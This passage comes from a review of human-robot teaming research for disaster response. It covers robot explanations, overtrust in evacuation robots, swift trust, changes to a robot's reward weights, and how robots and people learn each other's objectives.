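| The same, with reasons | 47% | 71% | 30 | 37 |
| Reasons once, then fewer messages when time was short | 44% | 69% | 34 | 37 |

In the divided task, any regular reporting improved awareness. In the shared task, where people already had to pay attention to the robot, only the version that kept giving reasons improved it significantly compared with the nearly silent one. Average workload was lower with the messages, though not significantly, which is evidence against the worry that explanations always overload people.

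The measure of team performance combined the time left over, the share of victims rescued and whether they arrived in the right order. Teams with the nearly silent robot ranked lowest in both tasks, but Verhagen and colleagues report no significant effect of the robot's communication on performance. With 18 people per version, they could have missed a modest effect.

People with greater awareness tended to be in better-performing teams. In the shared task, each extra percentage point of awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of performance. At that rate, the 15-point gap in awareness between the nearly silent robot and the one that kept giving reasons would correspond to about 4 points of performance. But greater awareness may not have caused the better performance, because people whose rescue is going well may have more attention to spare for the robot.

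The awareness questions also measured something different from what demonstrations teach. Most were about where the robot was, what it had found and what it was doing. Only one of the eight questions in the divided task was about what it would do next, and none of those in the shared task were. The study is therefore better evidence about whether people know what a robot is doing now than about whether they can predict its next route.

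The evidence here is better for a change in coordination. People who received reasons were more willing to let the robot collect a victim they had found. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that a message about which victim the robot was going to fetch stopped people from going for the same one.

A robot's explanations may add little when its behaviour is already easy to follow. *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams* (Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues, 2021) found that in a simple task, an agent was no more predictable when it explained its actions than when it only reported them.

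The timing and amount of explanation can do harm. In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023), 60 people had eight minutes to rescue victims with RescueBot, a robot that offered suggestions and reasons for them. A critically injured victim was worth six points and a mildly injured one three. For one group, the robot gave more reasons when it predicted the person would do badly. This group averaged 19.2 points, compared with 25.0 for a group that received varying amounts of explanation at random, a difference worth nearly one critically injured victim.

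The people who were struggling had the most to read, which probably slowed them further. Yet this group was more satisfied with the explanations than the comparison group (4.23 against 3.74 out of 5). In two other groups, the robot adapted its explanations to people's trust or workload. These groups trusted the robot more than the comparison group did but did not score significantly higher. Asking a team whether it likes the robot's explanations is therefore a poor way to tell whether they help.

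### Following a robot that has gone wrong

A team can also come to harm by relying on a robot too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people, one at a time, in an ordinary navigation task, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and all 26 people followed the robot.

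According to *The Development of Overtrust*, people followed a robot even when they noticed it was going the wrong way. Overtrust is therefore different from a lack of understanding. The schoolteacher who thinks the shelter robot never crosses rubble is mistaken about what it will do. Someone who follows a robot despite seeing that it is lost understands the problem but still makes the mistake of relying on it.

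Lessons about a robot's objectives can correct the schoolteacher's mistake, but they don't address overtrust and could make it worse. Each demonstration shows the robot taking its best path, so a learner may watch a dozen trips without seeing it fail. The reward function describes the robot's objectives but not how often its sensors miss a hole in the floor. When the robot crosses a bank of debris because its reward function penalizes the detour more, its choice doesn't show that the bank will hold a person, but a volunteer might assume it does.

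Later work supports the finding that people readily follow robots in an alarm. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it. The study didn't test whether people would follow a robot that had just got lost. It also isn't an independent replication, because Alan Wagner worked on both this study and the earlier one.

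People are much harder to lead in simulations with a crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had people walk through a virtual office behind a robot that took them in a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency began, the robot pointed to one exit and a crowd ran towards another. The share of people who followed the robot depended on its message:

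| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| An invitation to follow, with no reason | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than silence, so the experiment doesn't establish that an empty reason persuades people. But the most persuasive message wasn't a good reason either, because the two exits were equally far away. It made people more likely to obey the robot without giving them a better way out. Designers who judge an explanation by how many people obey the robot could easily mistake this for success.

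The gap between 12% in the simulation and everyone in the smoke may come from the crowd, the lack of real danger or both. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger increases reliance, perhaps because people hand responsibility to the robot. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) still describes the influence of emergency type and people's attitudes to automation as speculative.

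In the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), Wagner said that the question might now be how to stop people trusting such robots too much. The shelter team's lesson could sensibly include some of the robot's failures and a rule for when to ignore it. But the people who followed the faulty robot had already seen it fail, so showing a failure may not be enough. The team might need to practise leaving the robot and finding their own way.

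### Trust that has to start at once

Even a cautious ad hoc team has to begin with swift trust, since its members can't spend several weeks seeing how the robot performs. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, measured how this trust changes when robots stop responding. In a former department store in Bristol, 22 people each searched for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. One participant was a police officer, another was a firefighter, and the rest were members of the public. About two-thirds of all the participants had no experience with robots.

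Participants scanned codes with a tablet and called a robot over when a code showed a damaged pipe. Two experimenters steered the robots, which appeared to drive themselves. For half the participants, the robots stopped answering calls between the third and sixth minutes.

| Average per person | Robots answered throughout | Robots stopped answering for three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
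| Codes scanned alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Codes scanned with a robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

Afterwards, people whose robots had stopped answering trusted them significantly less than the other group did. They still completed about as many joint tasks, because most returned to those tasks once the robots responded again. However, the interruption delayed them by over two minutes, which could matter in a real gas leak. One participant said they would have died if the leak had been real.

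The interviews show how people fill gaps in their understanding. The tablet showed a warning of a possible communications problem, and after that, anyone who called a robot saw a message that it was unavailable. Even so, some people thought the robots were being selfish, others thought they were doing something more important, and one started with a technical explanation but came to doubt the robots' integrity after several failed calls. Some also said one robot was slower than the other, although both were the same model and moved at about the same speed. A volunteer who watches the shelter robot without a lesson could be just as confident in mistaken ideas about it.

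Initial trust came partly from things unrelated to the robots' behaviour. One participant trusted them because a university had brought them, and another because they looked well made. When Milivojevic and colleagues asked what mattered most for trust, most people chose capability, and the next largest group predictability. Lessons about objectives mainly help with predictability, and people will still lose trust in a perfectly predictable robot if it can't do the job.

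Many people thought a proper explanation could repair trust, though one said she would return only to "half trust". The researchers tested no explanation fuller than the tablet's short messages. A sentence in the briefing about what the robots do when they lose contact would have been easy to add, and might have spared people some of the calls and guesses about motives.

### Explaining during the work or teaching before it

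Explanations during an emergency take attention when people have least to spare. The Minecraft experts slowed down when they had explanations, and the rescuers who were doing worst lost points when RescueBot gave them more to read. In a second experiment on the virtual evacuation, Nayyar and colleagues found that a long message added 7.47 seconds to people's evacuation time, but no more of them followed the robot than with a short one. They also note that emergency workers learn to avoid conversation during an evacuation because it slows people down.

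*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI and reached a similar view. Explanations can hurt performance if they add to people's mental load or encourage them to rely too much on the machine. Time pressure makes this worse, because people may rely on a machine's suggestions even when they find them less useful.

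Supporters of teaching can reply that a lesson takes time and attention before the work starts. A volunteer who has learned how the robot weighs rubble against extra steps doesn't have to read anything while she is holding up a wall. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. In a logistics game, people given early guided practice in using an AI partner's help worked with it more reliably than people who learned at their own pace, and tended to score higher. The partner's help made the most difference when the stakes were highest.

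This supports practice before the work, but the lesson was about when to use an AI partner, not about a robot's objectives. Practice can also teach the wrong habits. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe evidence that people who first train in all-human teams may do worse when they later work with AI, because they expect it to behave like a person.

The reply is also weaker for an improvised team, which has to delay its work to learn, than for a fire crew that can take a course at its station. Applying a remembered lesson takes some attention too, since the volunteer still has to notice the rubble and work out which way the robot will go.

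None of these studies compared a lesson beforehand with explanations during the same job, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement. It would be reasonable to teach lasting facts before work starts, such as how the robot weighs rubble against steps, and to use short messages for updates, such as that the robot is now going to recharge. The Minecraft novices' gain from short phrases supports keeping the messages brief. People who already work quickly should be able to turn them off.

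Telling people what to do takes even less of their attention than explaining the machine. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), software advised people managing several drones in a search-and-rescue task. They followed most of its recommendations and searched a significantly larger share of the area than without it. So a team can perform better without learning more about its machines. But this works only while the advice is good, and people may follow bad advice too, like the people who followed a lost robot through smoke.

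### Measuring accidents

Most of these experiments measured speed, scores, awareness or trust. Kargarnovin and colleagues' review suggests that this is typical. The performance measures it lists include accuracy, errors, time and mission success, but not injuries or near misses. It treats harm as part of ethics, the main subject of only 5 of the 104 studies it covers.

The experiments described here also did not test explanations on a working rescue crew. Milivojevic and colleagues had two professionals, and Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, consulted five experts about how to measure people's control over robots. Newer work still relies on people who are easy to recruit. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a study of how robots should make way for people in a virtual hotel fire, drew its 56 participants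 from the libraries, laboratories and teaching areas of two universities in Bristol. Experienced responders may ignore a robot's messages more easily than students do, or have less time to read them.

Serious injuries would be too rare to count in experiments of this size, but researchers could count near misses. Milivojevic and colleagues scattered 20 sheets of paper on the floor as hazards and told people not to step on them. They also tracked where people walked, so they could have checked whether people stepped on more hazards while trying to reach a robot that didn't respond, but they don't report this. Researchers could record each time the shelter robot has to brake for a person or someone is too close for it to stop safely.

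They would also need to record how long people spend near the robot, because a lesson may change that. Suppose an untaught team spends 5 hours near the robot and has 10 near misses, while a taught team feels confident enough to spend 12 hours near it and has 12 near misses. The taught team has half as many near misses per hour, but more in total. Whether the lesson made the team safer depends on how much of that extra time the work required.

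## Whether understanding lasts when the robot, the team or the situation changes

A lesson describes the robot as it was on the day it was taught. During a week-long job, a software update may change the robot's weights, an aftershock may put something in its path that the lesson didn't cover, and the people who took the lesson may go home. Narayan's delayed test showed how well people remembered a lesson a day or so later, but the robot they were predicting hadn't changed.

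### When the cost of rubble goes up

Suppose the shelter robot damages a track on debris, and engineers raise the penalty for crossing a patch of rubble from 3 to 5. The penalty for a step is still 1, and the reward for a recharge is still 3.5.

| Situation | Rubble costs 3 | Rubble costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, two extra steps to go round | goes round | goes round |
| One patch, four extra steps to go round | crosses | goes round |
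| One patch, six extra steps to go round | crosses | crosses |
| Three patches in a row, eight extra steps to go round | goes round | goes round |
| Three patches in a row, ten extra steps to go round | crosses | goes round |
| A charger just beyond one patch, no extra steps | crosses to recharge | leaves the charger alone |

With a single patch of rubble, people who trained before the change mispredict the robot's route only when the detour adds four steps. (Detours on a grid always add an even number of steps.) That mistake could matter a good deal, because someone who learned that the robot drives over such a patch will stay off it and stack panels on the clear ground beside it, where the robot now goes. An untrained colleague who assumes that robots avoid rubble would predict this route correctly.

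Lowering the penalty for crossing a patch would be more dangerous. At a penalty of 1.5, the robot would cross a patch instead of taking a two-step detour, and people trained before the change would think it safe to kneel there.

The software that chose the original demonstrations could also produce a short refresher. It already finds places where the robot's route differs from the one a learner expects, so engineers could use the old weights to represent what the learner expects. It would then pick out the four-step detour and skip everything that hasn't changed.

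Somebody also has to tell people that the robot has changed. In the original lesson, the robot crossed a patch of rubble instead of taking a four-step detour, so its penalty for crossing was at most 4 steps. In the refresher it takes the detour, so the penalty is now at least 4. A volunteer who thinks the robot's objectives are the same in both demonstrations can only conclude that the penalty is exactly 4 or that one demonstration was a fault. If the operator says "it avoids rubble more than it used to", the volunteer can discard the upper limit from the original lesson.

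### New hazards and new people

A burst water main could make the lesson incomplete even if the robot's software doesn't change. None of the three weights covers water, so unless the robot's sensors treat the flooded street as an obstacle, the robot will plan a route through it as if it were dry. A volunteer who knows all three weights may still expect the robot to avoid the water, because she would avoid it herself.

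Staff changes can remove all of a team's knowledge. If a team of three replaces its longest-serving member every morning, nobody who took the original lesson is left after the third replacement. Members who overlap can teach newcomers what they know, but they will also pass on their mistakes. Newcomers need the whole lesson while everyone else needs only a refresher, so a shared lesson fits neither group well. Jayaraman's simulated teams kept the same three learners throughout.

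### Robots with no list of weights

All the lessons based on demonstrations depend on the robot having a fixed reward function that the teacher knows. Some robots have no reward function. The simulated rescue robot in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) followed a flowchart of rules, such as checking for an earthquake before answering a call for help. A teacher could explain a flowchart like that directly.

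A neural network that turns camera images into movements is harder to teach volunteers about, because its policy is spread over a huge number of internal settings that mean nothing to them. Even if it was trained with a reward function, the network may not have learned to follow it in every situation. A language model that directs a robot may have learned mostly from text and recorded examples, with no single set of reward weights for crossing rubble and taking steps.

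A teacher could still watch such a robot, find the weights that best fit its behaviour, and teach those as an approximation. Suppose the fitted weights match the robot's choice to cross or go round in 90% of new scenes, and a volunteer's predictions match the fitted weights 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, she predicts the robot correctly 82% of the time (81% when both are right, plus 1% when both are wrong and the errors cancel out). More lessons could raise this to at most 90%.

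The errors may also be concentrated in the worst conditions. Weights fitted on dry, well-lit rubble could match the robot almost perfectly there and fail at night or in the rain. Tests of how well the approximation matches the robot should therefore use scenes like those at the actual site.

A robot that uses a language model can also explain its route in ordinary words, but a fluent explanation may not give the real reason. Engineers can test the explanation by changing what it mentions and running the trip again in a simulator. If the robot gives rubble as its reason for a detour but still takes the detour when the rubble is removed, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Asking the team whether the explanation was helpful wouldn't reveal this.

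### When the team is right and the robot is wrong

The medic who objects to the robot's stop at the charger understands the robot, but it isn't doing what she wants. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found a similar gap in a simulation. The simulated person and robot worked towards a reward function that only the person knew. The robot inferred it from her actions, while she estimated what the robot currently believed about it.

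In a cooking task, Li and colleagues varied how reliably a simulated person chose the best action. At settings of 1, 5 and 10, with higher settings meaning more reliable choices, her estimate of the robot's beliefs became accurate after about 260, 140 and 80 steps. However, the robot ended up surer of her true preference at 5 than at 10, perhaps because at 10 she made fewer of the choices that would have shown it what she wanted. Both partners were software, so the result shows only that a person can understand the robot sooner while teaching it less, and real people may correct this by complaining.

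*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way to repair a robot's wrong objective. Here the robot learns its reward function from people's demonstrations, rather than people learning the robot's objective. People may neglect something while demonstrating, especially when controlling several things at once. The robot then can't tell whether they don't care about it or just overlooked it.

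Suppose a firefighter guides the shelter robot along four routes. She keeps it off the rubble on all but one of them, where it crosses a single patch, but it passes people at distances of 1, 5, 2 and 6 metres. She may not mind how close it gets, or she may have been watching the rubble. Merker and colleagues describe her choice of route by

**P(route) ∝ e^(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)**

Each φ is a feature of the route, such as the patches crossed, and each w is how much she values it. Each β is how much attention she paid to that feature while demonstrating. If β is zero for distance from people, every possible w for that feature fits her routes equally well, so no analysis of those routes can recover the right one.

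The method works in four steps:

1. The software measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations.
2. It compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations, some of which take account of the feature and some of which don't. This is necessary because a variance in metres can't be compared directly with one in patches of rubble.
3. The robot names the feature that people most probably neglected, for example by reporting that it is uncertain how to handle distance from people, and asks for new demonstrations.
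4. The software learns the weights again. For the named feature it relies mainly on the new demonstrations, and for everything else mainly on the old ones.

Merker and colleagues first tested this method on a simulated robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. When one feature was neglected, the method recovered the right objective faster than asking about features at random did. When they added four irrelevant objects, a language model removed them from the list before the software looked for neglected features.

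Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current best attempt, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. The score is the change in the quality of the robot's chosen movements, divided by the difference in quality between the worst and best movements available.

| What people received first | Average change in score | Workload (0 to 100) | Preferred by |
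|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| The robot's current attempt | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| The name of the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Only naming the feature improved the robot's objective, and the gain was small. The gain also depended on the fourth step's extra reliance on the new demonstrations. Without it, the average change under the third condition was −0.017, about the same as under the other two. When all three conditions included it, the differences between them were no longer significant. So naming the feature seems to help largely because it gives the software information about what people were attending to.

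People who watched the robot's attempt often misidentified what it had wrong, so a team may struggle to spot a bad objective by watching the robot work. The study was easier than real life because the robot always named the right feature and participants knew all four objectives from the start. The software can ask only about features on its list, and the shelter robot's list has nothing about people. Somebody would have to add distance from people before the method could help.

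A team could probably spare the time for the three demonstrations, which took people about 50 seconds in total. But every successful correction changes how the robot behaves. If the firefighter teaches it in the morning to stay farther from people, the medic and the schoolteacher will still predict its old routes that afternoon.

### Learning in both directions

One answer is for people to learn about the robot while it learns about them. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an online game in which one person commanded three robot scouts. The scouts had to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. Along the way they could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore or collect resources. Only the commander knew how much each of these four goals mattered, expressed as percentages adding up to 100.

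In each round, every scout proposed a move and the commander accepted or rejected it. The scouts assumed that accepted moves were more likely to suit her values. They also assumed that she was trying to teach them, so she would choose the combination of answers that brought their estimate of her values closest to the truth. The scouts made only one set of proposals per round before acting, so she couldn't steer them by rejecting moves until she got the one she wanted.

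Yuan and colleagues divided 135 participants equally into three groups. The first saw only the scouts' proposed moves. The second also saw a short reason for each move, for example that it was among the best for saving time. The third saw the reasons along with the drawbacks, for example that a scout would save time but explore less, and also saw how the scouts' estimate of the participant's values was changing.

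The researchers measured agreement by comparing how the goals ranked in importance. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite order.

| | Moves only | Short reasons | Full reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' estimate and the commander's values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| When the scouts' estimate settled | 25% of the game | 25% | 25% |
| When the commander's estimate of the scouts' values settled | no improvement | 75% of the game | 50% |

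People who saw explanations gave the scouts more useful answers and understood the scouts better. Full reasons improved people's understanding more than short ones did, but the scouts learned about equally well with either. Even the best score is modest, because a score of 0.5 means roughly a quarter of the pairs of goals were in the wrong order.

If an hour's work followed the same pattern, the robots would settle on their objectives after 15 minutes and the commander would catch up after 30 or 45. Until then, she would be relying on an outdated idea of what they were trying to do. Without explanations, she might not catch up at all.

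The experiment doesn't show that mutual learning makes a team more effective, because Yuan and colleagues left its effect on performance for later work. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The scouts could generate accurate explanations because they planned with an explicit list of values, which a robot run by a neural network may not have. They also had just one commander. If a medic accepts a fast route over rubble and a firefighter rejects it, the robots receive contradictory feedback, and somebody has to decide whose values they should follow.

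### Noticing that someone is out of date

A robot that keeps track of what people believe could tell them when something has changed. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), 110 people worked online with a simulated robot that put away a ball and a teddy bear. People saw where the toys were, then fog covered the room and the toys swapped places. The software used what each person had been able to see to estimate what they believed.

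Two versions of the robot told people about the swap, and one of these also asked whether they still wanted it to pick up that toy. Two other versions carried on without mentioning the swap. People rated the versions that reported it as more transparent, a score that combined how well they felt they understood the robot, how well they felt they could predict it, and whether it behaved as they expected. These ratings were people's impressions, and Angelopoulos and colleagues didn't test whether people could correctly predict the robot's next move.

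People may also refuse to believe the correction. Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Handle The Truth?*, ran a similar test in person with 98 people and the humanoid robot Pepper. After participants watched three coloured balls go into boxes and left the room, an experimenter swapped two of the balls. When the robot tried to correct them, only 8 of 50 people accepted what it told them. As a group, those 50 people trusted the robot no more than a group whose robot went along with the mistake.

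The other 42 had seen the balls go in and couldn't see inside the boxes, so their doubt was reasonable. A volunteer who has watched the robot cross a patch of rubble all week has equally good reason to expect it to cross again. An announcement from the operator, followed by a demonstration at a real patch, would probably persuade her better than a message from the robot.

Both studies dealt with false beliefs about where objects were. To correct outdated beliefs about its objectives, the robot would need a record of which version of its weights each person had learned. A dated list of who took which lesson would be enough, and keeping one is much simpler than inferring beliefs. After an update, the operator could use the list to see who needed the refresher.

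Van den Bosch and colleagues studied what people notice when the robot can learn too, a process they call co-learning. Forty-five people each worked with the rule-following robot to rescue victims from a simulated earthquake. At first the robot drove through mud, which slowed it down, but it would plan routes round the mud once somebody taught it to. It also took shelter in a doorway before each aftershock, and people had to work out why.

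One group could learn about the robot only from its behaviour. The other could exchange explanations and instructions with it, and if they missed something, headquarters asked them to think about why the robot was behaving that way.

| | Behaviour only | With explanations and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that mud slowed the robot | 7 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
| Knew how to tell that an aftershock was coming | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
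| Expected the robot to cross mud at the end | 8 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| Average hits by aftershocks | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| Mental effort (out of 20) | 6.6 | 9.7 |

At the end, 14 of 44 people still expected the robot to cross mud. Some of them may have been right, since the robot changed only if somebody taught it, but the counts don't show how many. The prompts clearly helped people understand the aftershocks, but only one performance measure, the number of hits, improved significantly. The prompts also made the task more demanding, in a simulation where most people felt little time pressure.

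Participants kept inventing reasons for what they saw, which shows how an outdated belief can survive. One who watched the robot drive through mud decided that robots were allowed in mud and people weren't, while another assumed it would avoid mud without help. Several in the first group thought the robot in the doorway was doing nothing. A volunteer who sees the shelter robot take an unexpected detour could likewise invent a reason and never suspect an update.

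An outside observer might notice problems that the team misses. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI coach that watches a team at work and estimates what each member is trying to do. When members' intentions clash, the coach suggests that they pause and reconsider the plan. In a randomised trial with two-person teams on simulated tasks, including a flood rescue, the coach significantly improved performance with few interruptions.

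The coach first has to learn how teams behave from recorded practice sessions, some of which a person has labelled with the members' intentions. An improvised team has no such recordings, although recordings of other teams might be enough. The coach also needs to see everything its team members can't, which is easy in a simulation but very hard among collapsed buildings. It detects conflicting plans rather than false beliefs about the robot, so it would step in only after a volunteer's false belief had affected what he was trying to do.

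The operator can check for a change more easily by radioing the nearest person to ask which way the robot will go. If that person is normally right 95% of the time, the chance of two unrelated mistakes in a row is 1 in 400, so two wrong answers in a row would be a good reason to check whether something has changed. But the questions have to involve the trade-off that changed. A volunteer could answer correctly about two-step detours all day, and nobody would discover that she is wrong about four-step ones.

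### Adapting or staying predictable

The best reason to let a robot adapt is that its designers can't foresee every disaster. A robot with fixed weights on its objectives will stop to recharge while taking bandages to a bleeding patient, just as it would while delivering blankets. Teaching the team to predict this stop doesn't prevent the delay. Adaptation also lets strangers correct the robot without waiting for an engineer.

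Keeping the weights fixed lets people keep using what they have learned and gives the operator something definite to teach newcomers. It also makes an unexpected route a useful warning of a fault. If the robot adjusts all the time, people can't easily tell whether such a route reflects a fault or a new preference.

How often the robot changes may matter more than whether it changes. Suppose a better objective saves two minutes on each delivery, but three people each need a five-minute refresher to learn it. The team makes up the 15 minutes of lost work after eight deliveries. If the robot changed every five deliveries and each change required a new refresher, the team would lose more time than it saved, even if every change was an improvement. This calculation leaves out accidents, which would be another reason to avoid frequent changes if people were slow to catch up.

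A reasonable compromise is to hold the weights steady during a job and change them at breaks, when the operator can announce the change and show the routes it affects. In an emergency, the operator could still override a single trip without changing the weights. This would suit the medic with the bleeding patient, who objects to one detour, not to recharging in general. Waiting for breaks to change the weights would not work if the situation changes faster than the team takes breaks.

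No experiment described here compared these arrangements. A useful experiment would give teams of three people a robot whose objective became wrong halfway through the work, and would replace one team member at the same time. Some teams would keep the original robot, some would have one that adapted continuously, and some would have one that changed only at an announced break. The researchers would need to test how well people predicted the robot's behavior both where its route had changed and where it hadn't, since people who know that something has changed may start to doubt things that are still true. They would also need to record late deliveries, time spent near the robot and how often it had to brake for someone. If the announced change produced nearly as many deliveries as continuous adaptation, with less emergency braking, teams would have little reason to let the robot change in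 the middle of a job. If waiting for the break made deliveries too late to help patients, the case for continuous adaptation would be much stronger.
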